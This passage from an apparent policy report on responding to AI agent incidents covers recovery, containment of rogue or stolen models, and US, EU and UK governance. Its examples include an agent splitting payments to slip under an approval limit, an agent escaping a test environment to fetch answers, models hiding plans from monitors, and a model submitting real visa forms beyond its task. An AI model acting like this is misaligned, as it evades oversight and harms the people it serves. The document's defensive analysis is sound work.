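Restoring an agent system is harder than it sounds. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected 128 public reports of people trying to recover from AI agent failures, such as crashes or wrongly deleted files. Only 19 describe a full recovery. Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, worked in one of 15 reports. People may be more likely to report failures than uneventful restores, so the true success rate could be higher. The reports also mostly concern everyday agent software, not frontier developers'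 test systems. Still, a company should not rely on a rollback feature it has never tried.

Before restarting, staff should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also suggest replaying the recorded incident to see whether the strengthened controls would catch it. A control designed around that one recording can pass this test too easily, so staff should also try variations, such as the same action at a slower pace or through a different tool, and check that the alarm goes off before any harm occurs.

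No test can rule out another incident, so the agencies ask a company to document its decision to restart the agents and the risk the company accepted. The record should name a person who had the authority to refuse the restart. If it names only a committee, each member can later say the others decided. The team that loses money while the agents are off should give its view but not make the decision.

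### Do not train the behaviour back in

Recovery is more complicated when the incident happens during training, because the model is still changing. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment, finds the answers online and gets full marks. If engineers fix the flaw that let it out but still use that score in training, they reinforce the behavior of breaking out.

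The agencies therefore call for "training-safe recovery". According to the National Law Review's summary, such recovery must not reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Engineers can avoid reinforcing the behaviour by discarding the scores from the affected runs. They may also have to return to a copy of the model saved before training first rewarded the behaviour. Going back further takes more computing time, but the copy from the day before the alert may already show the behaviour. Testing several older copies would help engineers find out when it began.

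Concealment is harder to avoid. If a company penalises the model whenever a monitor sees it planning to break a rule, the model can reduce the penalty either by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the reasoning that the monitor reads. The monitor will flag fewer plans in both cases. A company can guard against this by keeping at least one monitor out of the training process and using it only for checking. It should also keep the incident replays it uses as tests out of the training data, or the model may learn to recognise them.

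### An example with unauthorised payments

Agents already in use cause incidents as well. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident related to AI agents. Suppose a company runs agents that pay suppliers on behalf of 40 business customers. Each agent needs a person's approval for any payment over €5,000. One customer's agent finds nine overdue invoices for €18,000 each. The payment system blocks it from paying the first invoice in full, so the agent splits each one into four payments of €4,500.

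| Time | What happens | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The agent sends the first of 36 payments, worth €162,000 in total | |
| 14:31 | A monitor notices repeated payments just below the limit and pages the duty engineer | Treating it as the customer's bookkeeping problem |
| 14:36 | The engineer freezes the agent and cancels its payment token | Waiting to learn whether an attacker is involved |
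| 14:45 | The bank holds 16 payments, but 20 have already gone out | Having only the bank's general helpline number |
| 15:00 | The incident lead suspends payment rights for all 40 customers' agents | Stopping only the first agent |
| 15:30 | Investigators copy the logs, the invoices and the refused request | Restarting the agent to ask what it did |
| 16:00 | The company calls the customer | Waiting for a full explanation |
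| 18:00 | A search finds the same pattern at two other customers the week before | Searching only Tuesday's records |
| Thursday | Engineers replay the incident with a limit per invoice instead of per payment | Testing only the exact same payments |
| Friday | The head of security approves a restart, with a person checking every payment for two weeks | Letting the sales team decide |

When the engineer acts at 14:36, nobody knows whether the agent split the payments on its own, which would make this a control incident, or followed hidden text in an invoice. The first hour of the response is the same either way, but the fix is different. A hijacked agent needs better protection against instructions in documents, while one that acted on its own needs a limit it can't get around by splitting payments, and perhaps further training.

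Shutting down all 40 agents completely at 15:00 would stop invoice processing for customers who have done nothing wrong, while stopping only one would leave the others able to do the same thing. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop recommended containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. Here that means withdrawing the agents' permission to pay invoices but letting them continue to read and sort them. This works only if engineers have already separated the two permissions.

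By 14:45, €90,000 has left the account, and resetting the agent will not bring it back. Hapuarachchi found that none of the agent software he examined for everyday coding work could compensate for effects outside its own system, for example by requesting a refund. An agent restored to its 14:00 state would treat nine paid invoices as unpaid and might pay them again, so staff need to compare its records with the bank's before they restart it. The customer may decide to let the 20 payments stand if the suppliers were owed the money, but someone should first check the invoices that no person approved.

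### How other guides compare

The company in this example would find the October practices useful but would have to adapt them, because the agencies wrote them mainly for training and testing. Three other guides are more useful to organisations that use AI.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote its AI-IRS approach book for policymakers and for organisations that deploy and operate AI. The book assumes that incidents are inevitable and adds two criteria to ordinary incident response, which are whether responders can observe what the system is doing and whether they can control it. Responders who cannot tell how far a problem has spread may suspend far more than they need to. This warning usefully balances advice that concentrates on stopping agents, because a hospital or a bank may do harm by switching a system off. AISI states in its summary that the book is not a list of best practices,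 so an organisation still has to write its own playbooks.

Brennen's guidebook for In-Q-Tel (2026) is broader and, with its containment plan for each AI system, more practical. It divides incidents into unintentional ones, such as discrimination and user error, and intentional ones, such as poisoned training data. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women would therefore count as an incident, whereas under the agencies' definition it would not if the tool was doing its assigned job. The classification comes from a 2021 white paper, which predates today's agents. Its closest match for a control incident is "unauthorized decisions", a category that offers little guidance on dealing with several hundred agents at once.

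The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wrote its incident response framework for security teams defending AI systems against attackers. The framework is a natural starting point when someone has poisoned a company's data or stolen its model, but it is less useful when an agent does something unintended and no attacker is involved.

A frontier developer should start with the October practices, because they cover model weights, training and large numbers of agents. A company that only uses AI would do better to start with In-Q-Tel's containment plans and Japan's two criteria, and use the agencies' advice on evidence and restarting.

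### What NIST's workshop found missing

NIST IR 8621, the report on the agency's May 2026 workshop, describes gaps that none of these guides fully closes. Ordinary security tools monitor networks, computers and user accounts, but may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, so participants also wanted records of the model's reasoning, according to ExecutiveGov. They also asked for better management of the accounts that agents use, and for common formats for documenting incidents. Without these formats, a developer, a cloud provider and a victim may spend their first day working out whether their records describe the same event.

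NIST's planned revision of SP 800-61 may fill some of the gaps. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST may also update its log management guide, SP 800-92, to cover events in a model's lifecycle and the evidence investigators need. The agency intends to set up a community of practitioners to advise on further guidance.

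The split between Parts A and B makes sense for drafting the guidance but could be awkward for responders, who often cannot tell at first whether an agent was hijacked or went astray by itself. A shared opening procedure would solve this. If NIST drops Part B, companies that use agents would still lack federal guidance written for their most novel problem.

New guidance also takes time to reach the people who need it. NIST (2025) published the current edition of SP 800-61 on 3 April 2025 and dropped the old four-phase cycle. NIST (2026), the programme for a workshop 13 months later, includes a talk by Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team. In his abstract, Saul still presents the four phases as NIST's framework and argues that each needs rethinking for AI. He also warns that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans.

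### What outsiders can check

Frontier developers have published more about past incidents than about their plans for future ones. Anthropic has disclosed how many test runs it searched, and OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it has response plans, and California's law requires large developers to describe theirs in general terms. But a company can say it has plans and describe them generally without disclosing which roles have the authority to stop a training run or how long that would take.

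An outsider cannot check whether a duty engineer has permission to pause a valuable run at night, whether the inventory includes every agent, or whether the company has ever tested its new controls by replaying an incident. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed playbook would help an attacker, and perhaps an agent that came across it. Companies could still publish a few results without revealing their methods, such as the time from alert to full stop in their latest drill and the number of agents missing from the inventory.

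In the October practices, the agencies recommend that independent auditors assess companies' controls and detection procedures, and that companies share details of incidents with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. They also want a report after each recovery. Outsiders would probably learn more from such a report than from any published plan. But the National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations and after-action reports, where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. A company that follows this advice may learn a great deal from an incident and be able to withhold most of it from regulators, victims and other developers.

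## Containing a system that its developer can no longer control

Every copy of the models behind the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's own computers, and the company still took ten days to shut them all down. Containment is harder when a model runs on computers its developer cannot reach. This can happen because someone has stolen the weights, the developer has published them, or an agent has gained access to machines without permission. The developer can still explain what the model can do, but other organisations have to stop it.

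### Who else can act

A large model needs expensive chips, a network connection and a lot of electricity, and whoever supplies these can cut them off. The times in this table are rough estimates, which assume that someone has already identified the right machine or account and that the organisation has the legal right to act.

| Who | What they can do | How soon | Cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
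| Cloud provider | Freeze an account, cancel its credentials, save a copy of the machine for investigators | Minutes to hours | Low if the intruder opened the account, high if it belongs to a hijacked business |
| Data-centre operator | Disconnect or power down equipment | Minutes to hours | Other customers on the same equipment go offline |
| Network provider | Block certain addresses or isolate a network | Hours | Innocent users of the same addresses lose access |
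| Platform that hosts code or models | Remove a file and warn people who downloaded it | Hours | Low for a malicious file, higher for a popular model |
| Police | Obtain records, seize servers, arrest the people running them | Days to months | Seized servers may also hold other people's data |
| National government | Warn the public, coordinate the others, order a shutdown where the law allows | Hours for a warning, longer for an order | Almost none for a warning, possibly severe for a shutdown |

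A cloud provider can usually act fast and do the least collateral damage, but someone has to alert it first, because it doesn't routinely inspect what customers run and a stolen model looks much like any other heavy workload. RAND recommends tracking computing resources, which could narrow down where a large model might be running. Tracking would help much less with a small model that fits on an ordinary computer.

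If an agent is running inside a hospital's cloud account, freezing the account would stop the agent but also take down the appointment system. Saul (2026), of Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without disrupting production systems, and what harm doing nothing could cause. Only the hospital can answer these questions, so the cloud provider needs to know whom to call there at night.

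### An agent on other people's machines

If one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had copied its model's weights to a rented server, a shutdown at OpenAI would have left that copy running. Responders need to find out early whether the weights have been copied elsewhere.

An agent can leave working code on other machines even if its model never moves. According to TechRadar, the victims of the 2026 incidents included a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI, a public library of Python software. A library can delete such a package within hours to prevent new installations, but someone still has to find the owners of the machines that already have it and persuade each of them to clean their machines.

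Potential victims can also set traps. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA suggest that developers place canaries in their test environments, according to The Vanguard USA. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that no legitimate program should access. A bank or a ministry could use the same method to detect an agent on its own servers, at little cost and with few false alarms.

A system administrator can lock out an intruder without knowing who sent it, but a government deciding how to respond to an attack from abroad has to consider who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an account of exercises in which players advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identifies attribution as a key need in shaping the international response.

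### Stolen weights

For a short time after a theft, responders might still recover the model file. If the thieves sent it to a rented server, the cloud provider can freeze that server and check whether anyone has copied the file elsewhere. Once a copy has left the server, nobody can prove they have found every copy, and the developer should assume the thieves have the model permanently.

The options then depend on the thief. Cloud providers and the police can act against a criminal gang that rents computers. A foreign intelligence service that runs the model in its own data centre is out of reach of everyone in the table except its own government. The victims' best protection is then to know what the model can do, and the developer is best placed to tell them.

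Ortega, of Apollo Research, would require a developer to notify a government agency of an incident within 24 hours, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. This arrangement is well suited to a theft, because the developer's staff would otherwise have to contact cloud companies, network providers and possible targets while still searching their own systems for the intruder.

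Preventing the theft of a model's weights takes far fewer resources than containing the model afterwards. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls that a company could introduce within six to twelve months to counter 31 feasible routes of attack. The controls address organised criminals and insiders, so a company that adopted every control could still lose its weights to a determined state.

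A competitor can also acquire a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. US agencies accuse six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The original developer can close the accounts that collected the answers, but it has no control over the new model. A response plan that starts only when weights are taken would not cover distillation.

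### Published weights

When people misuse a model that its developer runs, the developer can block users, limit how often they query the model, disable features, restrict what customers may use it for, or withdraw it (Tech Policy Press, 2024). These measures work because every request passes through the developer's computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic saw people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported their accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to ban.

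A developer cannot recall published weights because each downloaded copy works without any contact with the developer. The developer can take down the original file and publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, so Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by CBS News, calls them "effectively meaningless".

Withdrawing a model can still reduce casual misuse. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent access from a cloud company, which can drop the model or filter requests to it. These measures would also hinder lawful users. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a public letter that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation supports their argument, since its staff turned to an open-weight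 model when commercial ones refused to help.

Responders also have to protect the targets. For example, if testers find that a newly published model can break into a common type of controller for water pumps, they should tell the manufacturer and the water companies before the public, because a detailed public warning would also help attackers. Water companies can take the controllers off the internet the same day and send staff to operate the pumps by hand. This is expensive and tiring, but it gives the manufacturer time to write a patch. Some old controllers will never get a patch, and their owners will have to replace them or keep them on a separate network.

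Defenders may get some warning before a downloadable model gains a dangerous hacking skill, because a closed model may show it first. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some closed frontier models on certain tasks, CBS News reports. Infrastructure operators should start patching as soon as a closed model shows such a skill, and assume that a downloadable model will soon have it too.

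Patching doesn't protect against biological weapons, so the response has to focus on the materials an attacker must buy. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders against known pathogens and refuse any order that looks dangerous. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also suggests monitoring the equipment used for bioengineering. Screening delays some legitimate research, and a single supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit.

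Open-weight models also leave police with less evidence. The company behind a closed model may have records of a suspect's conversations, but any records from an open-weight model are on the suspect's computer or a rented server. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. It recommends that the UK clarify how investigatory powers apply to open ones before that changes.

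### The danger of late detection

All these measures work better against a system that has not spread far. In a 2025 study of loss of control, RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Firewalls, malware detection and similar defences are essential, but RAND thinks they may not be enough.

Detection depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developer, with little independent checking. RAND points out that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Researchers have seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate, but there is no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs are the best warning. Two developers could therefore see the same behaviour and only one raise the alarm.

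RAND recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers set clear escalation protocols, train staff to use them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. The Hugging Face attack supports much of this advice, since OpenAI's isolation failed and its staff had no working rule for escalating an early warning sign.

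### Containing a system and then removing it

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, considers the case RAND warns about, in which a system is already operating outside anyone's control. He separates *containment*, which stops the system from acting freely, from *neutralisation*, which removes the threat. A contained system may be dormant or cut off but still intact. If the authorities restore the network before they neutralise the threat, the system can act freely again.

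He also distinguishes systems that deliberately resist control from accidents, such as trading agents that react to one another faster than people can follow. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic mechanisms that halt activity and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety limit is passed. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. For a system that resists, he prefers deliberate escalation, in which each step requires more senior approval and no measure is relaxed until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

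The severity of the incident determines how far either approach may go:

| Class | What the incident justifies | If the system resists | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolating a system or a single data centre | Automatic stop switches; human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Cutting networks; denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks |
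| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

His rule is to move up a class when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the stronger measure would cause. This protects bystanders, since a Class 2 shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. But if officials wait until the damage reaches that level, they will act too late against a system that is spreading quickly. They would do better to compare the harm a shutdown would cause with the harm they expect if they hold back, though that estimate will be very uncertain.

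Responders may also struggle to tell an accident from resistance in time. Six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and the outside researchers still disagreed about the agents' motive. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out how responders would make this distinction. He also does not cover detection or international coordination, and he admits that the boundaries between his classes are unclear.

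Neutralising the system could take much longer than containing it, because responders would have to search for hidden copies and check each machine before reconnecting it. One proposal is to restart data centres in a "safe mode" that allows diagnosis but not normal operation. The surest but enormously expensive method is to leave the affected equipment disconnected and replace it.

Gruetzemacher treats resilience, society's ability to withstand both the incident and the response, as a separate task. One part is making sure people can always regain control. For example, power stations should have physical shutdown switches that nobody can bypass by hacking alone, and autonomous robots should stop unless a human-controlled system regularly renews their permission to run. The other part is making a shutdown survivable, with backup power and reserves of food and medicine. A minister will be more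 willing to cut off a region's network if its hospitals can manage for a week without it.

These measures would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify than preparations for a rogue AI alone. They would still require a lot of money and expertise, and Gruetzemacher is unsure which organisation could manage the work.

### Drastic global options

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the US government. He considered electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and AI tools built to fight other AI.

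**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and data centres may also be well shielded. The pulses could badly damage the power grid, leaving people less able to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

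**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- *Routing.* The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data takes between networks. Washington would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- *Domain names.* The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. Vermeer thinks this is the more tractable target. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, however, and a capable AI might not need names at all.
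- *Physical connections.* There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Vermeer judges a full physical disconnection infeasible.

Any of these would at best slow the AI down or contain it. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet, while payments, emergency services and industrial controls were failing.

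Two proposed tools would use AI against a rogue AI. The first would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, and the second would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work, partly because defenders could run the second one on whole data centres. But both are speculative, and a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Gruetzemacher would use them to neutralise the rogue AI after other measures have contained it, because the tools cannot quickly cut off its power or network access.

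Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and expects them to be better when responders know where the target is. He also assumed no prior planning with other countries. With agreements in place beforehand, many local shutdowns could replace one global one.

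### Whether containment can work

Some people conclude from findings like Vermeer's that nearly all the effort should go into prevention. They argue that a sufficiently capable system would foresee the response and spread before anyone noticed, and that it would survive if responders missed even one copy. Gruetzemacher attributes the lack of research on managing such an event to the assumption that it can't be managed.

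He replies that people do not have to outthink the system, because some limits apply however intelligent it is. Software cannot move a switch that only a hand can reach, however well it plans. Enough barriers of this kind would force the system to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help, which could fail or be discovered. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that defences at the point of harm would also work against a malicious person with an obedient AI. They would also cover open-weight models, which containment at the source cannot do. However, defenders would have to protect every route to catastrophe, including routes nobody has thought of.

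A more modest case for response holds even if people could not defeat a superintelligence. Jackson (2026), writing for RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of national AI strategy. If weaker systems fail first and often, countries will need to handle those failures whatever happens later, and each one will give responders some practice. The two camps therefore disagree largely about whether people will be able to regain control of the first system that escapes.

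The well-documented incidents of 2026 were all partial failures, and people ended the most serious ones with familiar methods, such as replacing credentials and stopping the models. No model involved is known to have kept running outside its developer's control. These outcomes support the view that early failures can be contained.

It is weak evidence about a more capable system, though. OpenAI's agents had no apparent plan to survive a shutdown, yet they got back online after the first attempt to contain them. The record also includes only incidents that somebody discovered, so an agent that hid successfully would be missing from it.

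The same incidents partly support the case for prevention, because the failure of OpenAI's isolated test environment made a response necessary. But they give little reason to prepare for a global internet shutdown before fixing simpler problems. In both of OpenAI's cases, the agents had done all their damage to the outside organisation before OpenAI knew about it, so faster detection would have helped more than a more powerful shutdown method.

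## Organising the national response

Cloud providers, network companies, police and developers can each help contain an AI system, but in a serious incident a national government has to coordinate them. Its officials need to know in advance which body leads, which plan covers AI, who has the legal power to demand information or stop a system, and which technical team to call.

Most rich countries decided years ago how to organise their response to cyberattacks. They are still working this out for AI incidents, and the people who understand the models often work in a different part of government from the officials who can give orders.

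### The United States has a lead body but no finished plan

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

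Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the task force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. The task force will also recommend how the government could respond better, including by using powers it already has. Its report is due within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

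On 8 October Kupor told CNN that the government still had to make its notification and contingency plans. The task force has since made progress on notification, but the public accounts of its meetings mention no contingency plan.

A case at Anthropic showed why notification needed attention. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

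The task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) adds that the task force adopted a charter at the meeting and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability.

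The tone had softened by November. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fearing legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing a Bloomberg report, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer.

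Leniency may well bring in more reports than a threat that no statute supports. But a recommendation that federal agencies be lenient would not stop a victim from suing or a state from imposing a fine. Companies also have reason to wonder how long the leniency will last, since the FTC took steps towards legal action over product safety only days after they signed the White House accord.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the law firm Bracewell's note *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This gives companies another reason for caution, because their lawyers will want to know whether a report to Michael's office can end up with prosecutors. The task force will also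 write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures, which would be a good place to give credit for prompt reporting.

The most recent decisions on the accord came on 3 December, when six companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These steps may prevent some incidents, but they do not determine how the government would respond to one.

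### Federal documents, teams and powers

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave agencies three tasks on incident response. NIST was to work with AI and security companies to include AI in standards, response frameworks and response teams' equipment. CISA was to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow in a cyber incident, so that an agency's security chief would consult its chief AI officer and NIST's AI centre. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office were to encourage companies to share information about AI vulnerabilities.

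NIST has done the most visible work. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST counts the October practices as progress on the plan. The community of practitioners NIST plans to set up could also hold tabletop exercises, according to MeriTalk.

CISA had already published a separate document, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, in January 2025 after two exercises. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. It contains checklists of what to send, such as the system affected and the attacker's technique. CISA can then analyse the information, bring other companies into the discussion and publish a warning.

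The playbook suits an attack on an AI system, such as someone poisoning a company's training data. It suits the visa applications poorly, because there was no attack and the AI company itself caused the problem. It also gives CISA no power to make a company share information.

Officials who need technical help can turn to NIST, the NSA and CISA, which published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence tests frontier models. The NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center and access to foreign intelligence, which would help establish whether another state was behind an incident. CISA helps civilian agencies and infrastructure companies deal with intruders. None of the three has a general power to make a developer hand over an agent's logs or switch off a model.

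A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divides responsibilities in a major cyber incident. The FBI investigates, CISA helps the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the agencies know. The directive is a sensible starting point for responding when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, but it offers little help when an agent transfers money or operates machinery without hacking anything.

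Scott Kupor wants to hold developers to existing law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that the task force plans to work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Legal experts warn in the same article that lawmakers did not have AI models in mind when they wrote product liability and anti-hacking laws. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor also wants officials to be able to check companies' safety claims independently.

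Enforcement of this kind mostly comes after the harm. To stop a system during an incident, officials would need the developer's cooperation or a court order. One precedent for the latter is the warrant the FBI obtained in 2021 to delete hackers' code from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States. By then the hacking campaign had been public for over a month, and an AI incident may not allow that much time.

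### What CNAS found missing

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined federal preparedness in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), almost a year before the task force existed. The paper describes the Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves gaps in coverage and questions about authority unanswered. Technical expertise remains concentrated in a few companies. Their voluntary information sharing with the government already faces hurdles, and CNAS expects it to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from transparency.

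CNAS made six recommendations on incident response. The government has acted on some of them:

| What CNAS recommended | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Connect the agencies and other groups that would respond together | Partly done: the task force coordinates agencies, and three of them wrote the October practices jointly |
| Involve AI companies and experts in updating CISA's response playbooks | Members of a NIST consortium commented on the October practices, which are a separate document |
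| Give the AI industry seats in the planned AI-ISAC | The centre still appears to be a proposal |
| Hold regular exercises with companies and nonprofits | NIST has raised the idea |
| Set up a mechanism for reviewing incidents afterwards | The task force has not announced one |
| Discuss real-time response with other countries, including adversaries | The US and China have agreed to set up a channel |

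The lack of a review mechanism matters more than its place in the table suggests. OpenAI decided which parts of the Hugging Face attack METR and Redwood could examine. A federal review body with its own mandate could have asked about the rest. The United States had such a body for cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

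CNAS also wanted NIST's AI centre to lead on AI risks across the government, with enough money to do it. Trump instead gave the coordinating role to a task force under the intelligence director. Clayton can get the president's attention and call other agency heads, which a small technical centre in the Commerce Department would struggle to do at night. But the expertise is at NIST, so the task force needs a standing arrangement to call on NIST's staff.

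Two other CNAS proposals call for planning in advance. One is a plan for making information sharing and dangerous-capability tests compulsory if voluntary methods fail. The other is contingency planning for particular scenarios, so that ministers and legislators do not have to invent policy during an emergency. Kupor's remarks to CNN suggest that this contingency planning had still not been done eleven months later.

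### The European Union has strong powers over models

In the EU, one body has both expertise and legal powers, at least over the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce their duties under the AI Act. It can:

- demand documents and information from the developer (Article 91)
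- evaluate the model, with access to it through an interface or to its source code (Article 92)
- require the developer to correct a breach, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93)
- fine a developer that refuses (Article 101)

A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk.

These are regulatory powers, which take weeks to use. For example, the Commission consults a board of national representatives before an evaluation. In the first hours of an incident, Article 93 would be useful mainly as a threat, because a developer that ignored an urgent request could expect a formal one later, backed by a fine.

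The Commission's powers may also not cover incidents during testing. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might not have been able to use them for the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Member states supervise most AI systems built on these models. Suppose a scheduling agent at a hospital in Lyon starts deleting appointments. The French market surveillance authority would be responsible for the agent, and the AI Office for the underlying model. If the agent had also broken into another hospital's network, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, would investigate the intrusion. If one company made both the model and the agent, the AI Office could supervise both, which would remove one handover between authorities.

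The EU's crisis plan comes from cybersecurity. In June 2025 the member states adopted a "cyber blueprint" that sets out how national response teams, crisis officials and finally ministers work together when an attack affects several countries. The blueprint would be useful if an AI agent spread through European computer networks, but a chatbot that helped someone make a poison would require different responders.

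### The United Kingdom has expertise and emergency powers in different places

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI policy and includes the AI Security Institute, which has some of the strongest technical staff of any government. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's 24-country comparison, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

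The Institute researches and advises. It tests companies' models by agreement and cannot order companies to hand over records or withdraw a model. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the contact for intrusions. In a national crisis, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the government's emergency committee, with one department in the lead. The government appears to have published no plan specifically for AI emergencies, so officials would adapt these general arrangements.

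Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of electricity, money, communications or health services. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, presumably including ordering a data centre to shut down.

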